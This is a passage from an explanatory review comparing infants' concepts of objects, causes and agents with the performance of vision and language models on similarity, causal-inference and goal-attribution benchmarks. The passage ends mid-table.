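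A reaching test gave the same pattern. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, infants saw one or two objects go into a box that they could reach into but not see into. An infant who thinks a second object is in the box should keep reaching after taking out the first. The researchers measured this while the box was empty, so infants could not succeed by touching the second object. Both 10- and 12-month-olds searched correctly when position or movement showed that there were two objects, but only the 12-month-olds did when the only evidence was the objects' kind or properties. The agreement between looking and reaching tests makes it less likely that the younger infants failed because of the demands of one task.

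Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, proposed another explanation for the younger infants' failure. The duck-and-ball test requires infants to compare an event with the screen to one without it, which may be harder than following a single event. Infants do notice some changes within a single event. Lin and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that infants react when a large ball passes behind a screen too narrow to hide two balls, and then a small ball comes out.

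It is also uncertain whether 12-month-olds succeed because they recognise kinds. Xu, Carey and Quint (2004), in *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy*, found that infants of this age who saw two objects with different properties inferred two objects when the shapes belonged to different kinds, but not when both were, for example, cups of different shapes. This suggests that kind matters more to them than shape. But Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) point out that objects of different kinds also differed in more ways than objects of the same kind, so infants may have responded to the amount of difference. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, likewise explain infants' behaviour in these tasks by the features they have learned.

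The 12-month-olds also failed to infer two objects from a difference in size. Infants can notice such differences, so noticing one is evidently not enough for an infant to conclude that there are two objects.

### Choosing the odd one out

Large studies of kind concepts in models use similarity judgements. In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. The choice implies that the other two belong together. That judgement depends on the third object, since a dog and a wolf are an obvious pair next to a hammer but less so next to a cat.

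Researchers summarise many such choices by fitting a vector, a list of numbers, to each object. The dot product of two vectors, written xᵢ·xⱼ, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and a higher value means that the objects are more similar. For objects i, j and k, the formula is

probability of pairing i with j = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose the three objects are a dog, a wolf and a hammer:

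| Pair | Dot product | exp of dot product | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 7.39 | 76% | Hammer |
| Dog and hammer | 0.2 | 1.22 | 13% | Wolf |
| Wolf and hammer | 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% | Dog |

If a cat replaces the hammer, and the cat's dot product is 2.5 with the dog and 1.5 with the wolf, the probability of pairing the dog with the wolf drops to 31%, even though their dot product is still 2.

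The fitting program starts with random vectors and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It allows no negative numbers and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers, which pushes most of them towards zero. Few objects score high on any one dimension (a position in the vectors), so researchers can often name a dimension by looking at the objects that do, which might all be foods or round things.

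### Sixty-six dimensions

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare two models with people. The study's 1,854 everyday objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, of which the researchers used 4.7 million. The human choices came from 12,340 people who looked at photographs. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model, also received photographs, while the language model ChatGPT-3.5 received names and definitions. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number earlier work had found for people.

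| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the vectors predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible accuracy, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects the vectors place in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object that give 95–99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

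The first row measures how well the vectors fitted to each model's choices predict other choices by the same model. It doesn't measure agreement with people, so a model whose similarity judgments are consistent but strange could score high on it.

To measure agreement with people, Du and colleagues used every possible triplet of 48 objects. They measured the similarity of two objects as the proportion of triplets in which a person or model paired them, then correlated the models' similarities with people's. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, a small language model. These models and the two in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

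People and models both had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics, but people also had dimensions for red, white, black and yellow, and for shapes such as tubes. The models drew finer distinctions between kinds, such as fruit and vegetables, or livestock and wild animals. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red, while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective. When the researchers told ChatGPT to focus on red, it made the same choice as people. In that case, at least, it had the information about colour but gave it less weight.

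Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they require a correlation of only 0.2, which means one dimension may account for as little as 4% of the variation in the other. The dimensions depend partly on the fitting method. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the choices alone determine how similar objects are but not which properties make them similar. The ban on negative numbers and the penalty favour one set of dimensions over others. But these rules can't create meaningful dimensions by themselves. When the researchers applied the method to choices based on random vectors, they could not interpret the resulting dimensions.

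### The match to brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They had no odd-one-out choices for these photographs, so they estimated each photograph's values on the dimensions from the features of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. They then checked whether photographs with similar values produced similar activity in small regions of the brain. They also fitted a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from these values.

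In the direct comparison, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. With the fitted formula, ChatGPT's reached 90% and Gemini's nearly 100%. The match was strongest in brain areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

The direct comparison is more informative. All three sets of dimensions for the photographs were weighted sums of the same CLIP features, and the formula could reweight the dimensions to fit the brain data, which may have hidden differences between the sets. But the shared CLIP features cannot explain the whole result, because Gemini's dimensions matched several of these specialised areas better than CLIP's own did.

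Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, applied a linear transformation to the features of 20 vision models to fit 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements. They tested whether such fitting can identify the model that produced a set of choices, and found that the best-fitting model may not be the one that produced them.

### What models learn from text and pictures

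Similarity judgements combine many properties of an object into one choice. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked at the properties separately in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing human ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered non-sensorimotor properties, such as how good or exciting something is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words.

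The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

Some of the correlations between average human and model ratings appear in the published paper, and others in its preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023):

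| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concrete or abstract | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Easy or hard to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The split between sensorimotor and non-sensorimotor features is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The paper classes ease of imagining as non-sensorimotor, but GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, did as poorly on it as on sight.

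GPT-4 also learned from images, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% when Gemini, which learned from images and video, was compared with the text-only PaLM. This fits the idea that learning from images helps, and that the benefit spreads to related properties such as touch. But GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has published too little about their training to separate the causes. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a language model without image input, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for some of the improvement.

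Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can learn a good deal from text alone about which objects people group together. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and recorded its internal representations as it worked out which word each one described. The similarities between these representations predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices about photographs. This is more than halfway between the 33.3% expected from guessing and the limit of about 67% that people's inconsistency sets for any predictor.

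An object's material affects whether it breaks, and a glass cup and a plastic one can look alike. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people made the same odd-one-out choice for 47% of triplets of materials, which is well above chance but still less than half.

### Whether the agreement is inherited

Models learn from text and captions in which people have already sorted the world into kinds. A model can therefore learn that people group wolves with dogs, and reproduce that judgement, without sharing people's expectations about how either animal behaves. The questions Xu, Peng and colleagues used make it especially easy to reproduce human judgements this way. The models responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They consider the answers valid because the models' representations, learned from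 human writing, reflect the concepts people hold collectively. But a model could give the same answers if it had only learned what people say.

Comparisons between models support this objection to some extent. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, a network that learned from pictures without words, had mostly visual dimensions and very few that represented kinds of thing. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues report in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) that vision models agree with people substantially better after training on images with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images. Human labels and captions seem to contribute to the agreement, although SimCLR is also much smaller and older than ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini.

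A model's answers can also resemble human judgements more than its internal features do. Similarities based on Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based directly on its features correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1 the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen2-VL may answer from knowledge that is not central to how it represents the objects, or the researchers may have used a poor measure of its features.

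Concepts learned from other people are as real as any others. Children learn many categories from what adults say, and people blind from birth have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people. A blind person can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is a warning colour, but can't pick out a red cup by sight. So a concept learned from language can support some uses but not others, and a similarity test covers only one use.

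Most people shown a wine glass, a plastic copy of it and a plastic bowl would call the bowl the odd one out. If asked which would break when dropped, they would choose the real glass. Two models could both choose the bowl as the odd one out, while one predicts that the real glass will shatter and the other predicts that it will bounce. They would get the same odd-one-out score, but the second could break the glass if it were used to clear a table. More odd-one-out questions like this would not reveal the difference, because they don't require the model to predict what happens to an object.

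A test based on Xu and Carey's experiment would require a prediction. A tester could show a video model a cup going behind a box and a saucer coming out the other side, then remove the box to reveal only the saucer. To control for surface differences, the tester would also show the same final scene after a video in which only the saucer had gone behind the box and come out. If the model's surprise score is no higher after the first video than after the second, its ability to tell cups from saucers has not led it to predict two objects.

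## Causes

To follow the instruction "Don't break anything," a robot has to understand causes. It has to recognize cups and know which ones are fragile, and it also has to connect a broken cup with whatever broke it.

"Understanding causes" can refer to at least three abilities. Suppose a robot's arm touches a cup, which slides off the table and breaks. Causal perception is seeing one event as bringing about another, as when someone watching sees the arm push the cup off. Causal inference is working out a hidden cause from evidence. Someone who comes in later and finds only the pieces might consider where the robot is standing and whether a window is open. A counterfactual judgement is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the cup would have fallen without the robot's touch because a cat was already nudging it towards the edge.

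### Seeing one event cause another

In one of the psychologist Albert Michotte's displays, a red square moves up to a green one and stops, and the green square immediately moves off. People see the red square launch the green one. If the green square moves only after a delay, the impression fades, even though both squares follow the same paths.

Leslie and Keeble adapted these displays for six-month-olds. One group of infants watched a launching film until they lost interest, and then saw it backwards. Another group did the same with a film in which the green square paused before moving. Playing either film backwards reverses the movements, but in the launching film it also changes which square is the cause, because the green square now launches the red one. The launching group regained more interest, which suggests that these infants had seen one square as causing the other to move.

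*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment to test 13 openly available video diffusion models, which generate video by removing random noise step by step. The researchers added the same noise to the forward and backward versions of 1,232 real clips and measured each model's error in estimating the noise. This error is the surprise score, and a reversal counts as detected if the backward clip has the higher score.

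A model could do well by learning only how things usually move, for instance that people rarely walk backwards. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.0 Pro separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from clips without one, such as a car cruising along a road. They then calculated

causality index = share of reversals noticed in causal clips − share noticed in other clips

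The index is 0.10 for a model that detects 70% of reversals in causal clips and 60% in the others, and 0 for a model that detects 75% in both.

Several models detected reversals at rates above chance, though people did better on every type of clip except human actions. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were among the best at detecting reversals but had low causality indices, so a model can evidently learn which way time runs without being especially sensitive to causes. The highest indices were mostly in the Wan and CogVideo families.

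Even a positive index is weaker evidence of causal perception than the infants' behaviour. A launching film played backwards shows another possible launch, so infants had no impossible event to react to. A shattering vase played backwards shows pieces coming together into a vase, which a model may rate as improbable without connecting the breakage to the hammer. The index also penalises very good observers, since anyone who notices every reversal in both kinds of clip scores 0. This is probably why people's lead on it was modest.

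### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. A caused B to go through if B would otherwise have missed the gate, but if B was already heading for the gate, the collision made no difference to whether it went through. Both collisions may look like launches, so an observer has to work out the path B would have taken without A to tell them apart.

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) asked five vision-language models about such cases: GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three small open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. All five date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it compares models with individual people as well as with the right answers.

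In the physics task, people and models looked at 100 photographs of wooden block towers and judged whether each tower was stable. The 107 human participants got 65.6% right. GPT-4V and Claude 3 did slightly better than chance, but only GPT-4V's advantage was statistically significant.

The first causal task used 42 pictures of larger towers. Models had to estimate how many red blocks would fall if someone removed a grey one, and how responsible the grey block was for the tower's stability. GPT-4V and Fuyu estimated the number of falling blocks almost as accurately as people did. The second task used 18 drawings of two balls, with arrows for their paths. Models had to judge whether ball B went through a gate, and whether it would have done so without ball A.

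Two further tasks concerned psychology. In one, models saw an astronaut's route to some packages and had to infer which terrain was hard to cross and which packages the astronaut valued. In the other, a blue figure moved boxes while a red figure tried to reach a star. Models had to judge whether the blue figure was helping or hindering, and whether the red one would have succeeded alone.

The researchers measured how well each model fit people's judgements using R², roughly the share of the variation in those judgements that the model's answers account for. The table gives the closest model on each question, leaving out models whose answers ran opposite to people's. The last column shows how well the average human answer accounts for individual people's answers.

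| Question | Closest model | Model's R² | People's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is the grey block? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Did ball B go through the gate? | Fuyu | 0.067 | 0.556 |
| Would it have done so without ball A? | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |
| How hard is the terrain to cross? | All weak | At most 0.04 | – |
| How much is the package worth? | Claude 3 | At most 0.11 | – |
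| Is the blue figure helping or hindering? | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |
| Would the red figure have succeeded alone? | Claude 3 | 0.032 | 0.688 |

Some models gave the same answer every time. For every drawing, GPT-4V answered with complete certainty that ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A. Claude 3 and Fuyu rated every grey block as fully responsible.

The low scores are poor evidence that the models lacked causal concepts, because many models misread the pictures. Even Claude 3, which was the best at counting the blocks in the larger towers, was off by more than one on average. Most models had trouble identifying which way the balls were moving, although the instructions explained the arrows. The drawings also can't test causal perception, since nothing in them moves. More recent benchmarks such as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* include causal questions about real photographs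 and videos.

### Whether seeing better means predicting better

If poor visual perception explains these failures, a model should predict an event more accurately when it has identified the objects involved. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tested this with six models and three sets of simulated videos (Physion, Physion++ and CLEVRER). The Physion and Physion++ videos stop before the outcome, and the model must predict whether a moving object will reach a goal, such as a yellow mat.

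For each of 2,110 videos, the researchers also asked questions about perception and physics. The perception questions tested whether the model had identified the moving object, the goal, and anything that might affect the movement, such as a hole in a wall. The physics questions were about motion and spatial relations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, depending on whether the model had passed all the questions of one type:

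| Model | Perception passed | Perception failed | Physics passed | Physics failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 54.4 |
| o1 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 48.6 |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 49.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 49.2 |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT 7B | 39.0 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.9 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| InternVL 4B | 46.9 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

Better perception made almost no difference to the models' predictions. Only o1 and Video-LLaVA made clearly better predictions when they passed the physics questions. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts.

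Guessing is a simpler explanation. Most of these scores are near 50% on a yes-or-no question, and a guess is equally likely to be right whether or not the model has seen the objects. The researchers also point out that GPT-4o answered all five extra questions correctly for only 20.6% of the videos it predicted correctly. But a model that got each extra question right 73% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for about 21% of videos (0.73⁵). The figure may therefore reflect only how hard the extra questions were.

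CLEVRER includes counterfactual questions about colliding objects. GPT-4o described the scenes correctly 59.1% of the time when it got all the counterfactual answers right and 54.1% when it got them all wrong. For o1 the figures were 56.3% and 58.0%. Both models evidently had some difficulty beyond perceiving the scenes, but the results don't identify it.

### The blicket detector

The classic test of causal inference uses a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets can't be identified by their appearance. The machine may light up when at least one blicket is on it (an "any" rule) or only when every blicket is (an "all" rule). The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows.

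With four objects, there are 15 possible sets of at least one blicket and two rules, which makes 30 hypotheses. Each test rules some of them out, and the information gained, in bits, is

log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the blickets and the machine follows the "all" rule. Three well-chosen tests are enough:

| Objects on the machine | Result | Hypotheses left | Information gained |
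|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | 15 | 1.00 bit |
| 1 | Off | 6 | 1.32 bits |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 2.58 bits |

This learner was lucky to start with the right pair. Only 4 of the 15 possible combinations of objects turn on this machine, while 12 would turn it on under the "any" rule.

Four-year-olds can experiment to identify blickets, the objects that activate a machine. Under the "any" rule, a single blicket is enough to activate it, while under the "all" rule, every blicket must be present. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored about equally under both rules, averaging 12.45 actions for "all" and 12.39 for "any". Adults tend to assume the "any" rule, and so do language models. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the test into a text game and found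 that models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families did worse under the "all" rule. A program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions perfectly.

Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the test results from that program, their answers improved, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model was nearly perfect under the "all" rule. In another experiment, the models received evidence that a machine followed the "all" rule, then ambiguous evidence about new objects. Four-year-olds applied the "all" rule to the new objects, but most models, like adults, still tended to apply the "any" rule.

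The researchers suspect that models pick up this bias from text written by adults. They largely removed it by having a model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose tests to eliminate them. With enough hypotheses, the models did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule.

### Imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, attribute such failures to how models learn. They see language models as cultural technologies, like writing and libraries, that pass on what people already know. This kind of imitation is useful, but it depends on discoveries someone has already made. Children also innovate, by acting on the world and revising their ideas when the results don't fit. On this view, a model can reproduce known causal relations but should struggle to discover new ones.

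The published version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reports a test with everyday tools. Participants had to draw a circle without a compass, for example, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but the teapot would do the job. Participants also said which object went best with a compass. The table gives the percentage of expected answers:

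| | Goes with the usual tool | Can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing when it had to replace a tool, which fits the idea that it chose by association. GPT-4 was already within ten points of the children, so the results are stronger evidence that those models differed from children than that models have a permanent limit.

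Yiu and colleagues also gave language models a written description of the evidence that children had produced with a blicket detector. The models of the time failed to work out the detector's rule. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) reports a related test, in which models were given descriptions of a striped detector and a dotted detector that followed different rules. The models had to identify which of the two a new detector resembled.

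### Results from 2026

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, repeated the comparison with newer models and adults. Gopnik was among the researchers. The game had four objects, two of them causes, which the researchers called "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the blicket test. Players chose their own tests and stopped when they were ready. The table shows how often they got both the objects and the rule right:

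| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

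GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and it used slightly fewer tests in the "all" games it solved (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still trail the best human players, but they selected those players for their perfect scores. A better reason for caution is that the 24 games were six set-ups, each played four times, which makes them less informative than 24 different games.

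At least for small machines described in words, this result contradicts the 2023 finding that language models can't identify a new causal rule from evidence. Samiei and colleagues accept that some models can match people's accuracy, but suggest that people may still choose tests and evidence differently from the models. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) still argues that AI lacks abilities children have, using stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. GPT-5's success in a text game doesn't settle whether she is right, because the researchers had already specified the objects, the possible actions and the two rules.

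A learner outside the laboratory may have to think of a kind of rule that nobody has listed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a detector's rule partway through. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better with software that structured its investigation and checked for signs of a change. But the software already included the hypothesis that the rule might change, so the improvement shows that the model could use this hypothesis but doesn't show whether it would have generated it unaided.

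### What a model can learn from text

People often write about causes, such as a glass breaking because it fell or a plant dying because nobody watered it. A model that learns to predict words from such text also learns which causes usually go with which effects. It can then give a sensible answer, "it fell", when asked why a glass is in pieces on the floor, without any evidence about that particular glass. Alderete and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which models did much worse on causal questions about events after their training data ended, and performed close to chance on problems they couldn't solve by recalling facts.

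*Perception Without Engagement* (2026) tested 17 multimodal models and found that they made little use of video when looking for causes, and relied instead on what the text suggested. A model that could understand what a video showed did not necessarily use it as evidence.

Inventing a machine and a word for it makes it harder for a model to answer from memory, but only until the test is published. In the 2023 experiments, some language models cited the researchers' own articles about blickets as the source of their answers. A new name such as "nexiom" only partly solves this, because a model may still recognise the game and have learned that "any" and "all" are the likely rules. But training data can't show which objects are the causes in a newly generated game, so GPT-5 had to identify them from the evidence. It may well have learned its method of testing and eliminating hypotheses from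 text, but a method that works on new machines is more useful than a list of known causes.

In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) considers most written versions of children's reasoning tests trivial for the strongest current models, and suggests that the blicket test may work better with pictures. A multimodal version could use a lamp that responds to cups on a tray. In the first video, the lamp turns on only when the blue cup and the red cup are both on the tray. In the second, either cup is enough. Both videos end with the two cups on the tray and the lamp on, and the tester asks whether the lamp would go out if someone removed the blue cup. The right answer is yes for the first video and no for the second. A model that relies only on the question or the last frame would give the same answer for both videos, so it would always get at least one wrong.

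Letting the model choose which cups to try would also test how it looks for evidence. Among Samiei and colleagues' human participants, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects under the "all" rule, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's.

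## Agents and their goals

Suppose a dinner guest has reached for the salt twice, and someone then moves it to the other end of the table. People expect the guest to reach for the salt in its new place. A robot that had learned only where the guest's hand usually goes would predict a reach toward the old place, and might clear the salt away as unwanted.

Infants seem to have a concept of an agent as something that moves by itself, pursues particular objects rather than places, and takes efficient routes to them. The concept of a believer comes later. A believer acts on what it takes to be true, so it may look in the old place for an object that has been moved. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that children begin to pass false-belief tests between the ages of four and six. There is evidence that even six-month-olds take into account what an agent can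 see, so the two concepts overlap somewhat.

### The reach and the detour

In an experiment published by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in 1998, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, even though the arm moved as before, so they had evidently connected the reach with the original object. They showed no such preference when an inanimate thing replaced the hand. But in a later study by Luo and Baillargeon, five-month-olds treated a plain box as having a goal after they saw it start moving by itself.

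György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants expect agents to take efficient routes to their goals. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated figure jump over a barrier to reach its goal. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the figure made the same jump than if it took the new, straight path.

Infants would also have looked longer at the jump if they simply preferred familiar movements. Bogartz and colleagues raised the same objection to the rotating-screen test. Gergely and Csibra's study controlled for this by first showing other infants the figure jumping when the barrier was not in its way. The jump was just as familiar to these infants, but they did not look longer at it later.

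### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared infants with models on a set of such tests, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB). The benchmark's silent animations show simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving around a grid seen from above. An observer watches eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then an expected and an unexpected outcome. The main experiment tested 58 infants aged 11 months over Zoom, with 47 to 49 in each task.

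The three models were small neural networks trained on thousands of similar animations that showed only expected events, as in Moore and colleagues' tests. Two networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next video frame. A network's surprise score was its largest prediction error on any frame.

| Unexpected event | Infants | Models |
|---|---|---|
| After two objects swap places, the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | Looked longer | One expected the agent to return to the old place, and two had no expectation |
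| The familiar agent, rather than a new one, switches to another object | No reliable difference | No difference |
| The agent switches objects although it can still reach the usual one | No reliable difference | Higher surprise in the frame predictor |
| An efficient agent takes an old detour that it no longer needs | Looked longer | Higher surprise |
| An agent that always made pointless detours makes another | No reliable difference | No higher surprise |
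| The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No reliable difference | Higher surprise, but only if the barrier the key removes was absent |

The first row shows the clearest difference between infants and models. Infants expected the agent to pursue the object, while one network predicted that it would return to the place. The infants' result was only just statistically significant, but an earlier experiment with 24 infants had found the same.

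Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the models, expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient before. The evidence for this is weak. Infants did not look reliably longer when the agent took another pointless detour. The researchers rely instead on the lack of a significant difference between this task and the one with the efficient agent, which could mean that they tested too few infants. Even if infants do respond the same way in both tasks, a preference for familiar movements would also explain that, since the unexpected outcome repeats an old path in both.

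On a standardised scale, the networks' scores differed from the infants' by 0.30 to 0.49 on average. Because the infants' responses were small, a hypothetical model with no expectations would differ by only 0.14 and so would rank as the most infant-like on this measure.

### AGENT and the cost of a route

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark that uses 3D animations. Like BIB, it covers goals and efficient routes, and its training videos show only expected events. It replaces BIB's tool task with two others. In one, an agent makes a detour behind a screen, and the observer has to infer that the screen hides an obstacle. In the other, the observer has to infer which object an agent prefers from the effort it makes to reach each one. The benchmark leaves out false beliefs because young children understand goals and effort before they can pass false-belief tests.

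AGENT puts more emphasis than BIB on whether a model can apply what it has learned to new kinds of situation. Shu and colleagues compared a neural network, ToMnet-G, with BIPaCK, a program that has a physics simulator and a planner built in. BIPaCK assumes that an agent chooses the path with the highest value of

reward of the object reached − total cost of the movements

The program tries out different rewards and costs and simulates the path that each would produce. If D is the distance between a simulated path and the real one, it weights each possibility by

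e^(−0.2 × D)

Suppose an agent goes to a ball rather than a cube. The simulated path is 1 unit from the real one if the agent prefers the ball, and 10 units from it if the agent prefers the cube. These distances give weights of 0.82 and 0.14, so the two preferences, which started out equally likely, now have probabilities of 86% and 14%. The surprise score for a new video is the average distance between the simulated and real paths, weighted by these probabilities. If the distances are again 1 and 10, another trip to the ball scores about 2.3 and a trip to the cube about 8.7.

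The table shows how often each system gave the unexpected video of a pair the higher score, in per cent. Individual people managed 91%.

| | All kinds of trial in training | One type of trial left out | One of the four scenarios left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPaCK | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| ToMnet-G | 90 | 65 | 71 |

ToMnet-G reached 90% accuracy partly by predicting from the obstacles rather than from the agent's earlier choices. In the trials about preferences, it was always right when the less preferred object was harder to reach, but got only 57% right in the simplest trials, where both objects were equally easy to reach. When its training left out the trials in which an agent passes through a wall, it got only 5% of those trials right, nearly always rating the path through the wall as less surprising than a proper route. A model evidently needs some concept of solidity to judge which routes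 are efficient.

BIPaCK's success shows that a planner with knowledge of objects and physics is enough to pass these tests, but its designers supplied all three. The simulator also gave both systems the positions and identities of everything in the scene directly. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied a similar approach to BIB. Stojnić and colleagues point out that extending it to ordinary video is harder because a video does not label which shapes are agents.

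### Learning what is alive before learning what it will do

There are few published results for current vision-language models on BIB or AGENT, but in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested several recent models on a version of Woodward's experiment. They also studied whether a network learns to predict behaviour more easily if it first learns the concepts infants have.

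Each scene contains two objects and an actor, which may be animate, such as a girl or a dog, or inanimate, such as a suitcase. After the objects swap places, animate actors follow the object they approached before, while inanimate ones repeat their earlier path. Two networks learned to predict whether the actor would go left or right, and they differed only in that one also received the label "animate" or "inanimate", with no explanation of what it meant. After training on 320 examples, the network with the label predicted perfectly, while the other reached about 80% accuracy. With new actors, they scored 100% and 65%.

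This is a large advantage, but the label supplied the information that determined the right answer. Another experiment is more informative because both networks saw extra frames showing whether the actor had moved by itself, rather than receiving the label with the scene. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from 640 more and became almost perfect. The other learned the whole task at once and reached only about 74% with 1,280 examples. Learning the simpler concept first therefore saved data, at least when the researchers already knew which concept would help. It is not yet known whether this would help a large model trained on ordinary video.

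200 adults each watched one short video and chose which of two pictures came next. Animate actors moved by themselves, while a pendulum pushed inanimate ones. Eight vision-language models answered the same questions from up to ten frames per video. The table gives the percentage of expected answers. The last column shows how much more often people or models predicted that an animate actor would follow the object than that an inanimate one would.

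| | Animate actor follows the object | Inanimate actor repeats its path | Difference in percentage points |
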